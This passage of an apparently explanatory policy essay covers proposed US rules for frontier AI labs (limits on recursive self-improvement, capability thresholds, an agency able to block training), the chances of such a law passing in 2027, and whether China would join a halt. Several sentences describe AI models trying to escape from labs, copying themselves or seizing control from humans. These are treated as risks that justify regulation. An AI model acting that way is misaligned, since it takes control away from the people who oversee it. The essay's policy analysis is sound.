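4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a compulsory version of Anthropic's waiting period.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Under these rules, lab A would have to tell the authorities if its discovery counted as a serious incident. An agency could then test the models at B and C and block their training as well as their release. Neither SB 53 nor the order against Fable 5 could do that. But the agency would still have to decide to act, and it might hesitate to stop two companies over a third company's accident. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for such decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic made a similar complaint about the Fable 5 order.

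For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers limits based on capability rather than computing power. According to Parekh, an agency would hold back models that reached a capability threshold without matching safety and security. A lab would then have a reason to make its model safer, because doing so would allow it to continue. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. By contrast, Parekh notes, OpenAI's essay of the same day named no government role or enforcement for the limits it favoured.

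According to Stanton, Amodei wants a law because one uncooperative company could endanger the public even if all the others were careful. In June, before any of the year's training pauses, he had already asked for mandatory testing and a power to block models, so a rival's shutdown did not prompt the proposal. If Congress passed such a law and its members cited Anthropic's six-week delay, that would be some evidence that one lab's restraint can influence a government.

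Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said AI will be a top priority. But any bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate, because they had "seen the consequences of their inaction" in the midterm elections, where she said voters had shown they were unhappy about AI. Kingdon thought a new law needed, among other things, an unhappy electorate and ready-made proposals. Both would be in place if a lab shut down a dangerous model in 2027, though the president could still veto a bill.

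Individual states could act before the federal government does. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can exceed and, according to Parekh, sees California's and New York's laws as models to strengthen.

### The problem of China

Even an American law that stopped every American lab would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei argues that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead. A three-month halt would use up between a quarter and half of a lead of 6 to 12 months, and a year-long halt would use up all of it.

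His answer is to protect the lead while slowing down. Stanton quotes him calling for strong export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on China's remote access to data centres, and better protection for model weights and secret methods. He also wants a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. These measures might give American labs more time, but they would also give Chinese officials reason to suspect that American talk of safety is really about holding China back, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

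The main reply to Amodei's argument is that China's leaders have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI. A superintelligence that escaped from a Chinese lab would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and a catastrophe that began in California could kill people in Shanghai too. A Chinese national standards committee acknowledged this kind of danger in its 2024 *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which included the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. China already requires companies to register many public AI services, so it has some experience of controlling releases.

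*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Xi's statement at the September summit that AI must develop under human control with Trump's repeated dismissals of the idea that AI could threaten humanity. The two presidents' public remarks therefore don't support the simple view that the United States wants safety and China refuses it. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirmed the dialogue on risks and the incident channel.

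Still, none of these sources shows that China would stop. It is easy to list a danger in a framework or say humans should stay in control, and Trump's government signed up to the same dialogue while promising not to slow down. China also lets its companies publish the weights of strong models, which suggests its officials don't yet think those models could escape control. If they changed their minds, they could probably stop a Chinese lab faster than Congress could stop an American one.

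Beijing could have learned little from the suspension of Fable 5 about whether the United States would accept a mutual halt. The order was meant to keep foreigners away from a powerful American model, so Chinese officials had good reason to see it as part of the competition. They might respond differently if an American lab shut down a model because it had tried to escape, and Washington shared the evidence through the incident channel. But if only the most capable models behaved that way, Chinese labs some months behind couldn't reproduce the result on their own. Unless the Americans let Chinese experts examine the model, Beijing would have to trust its rival's account or wait until a Chinese lab had built an equally dangerous model.
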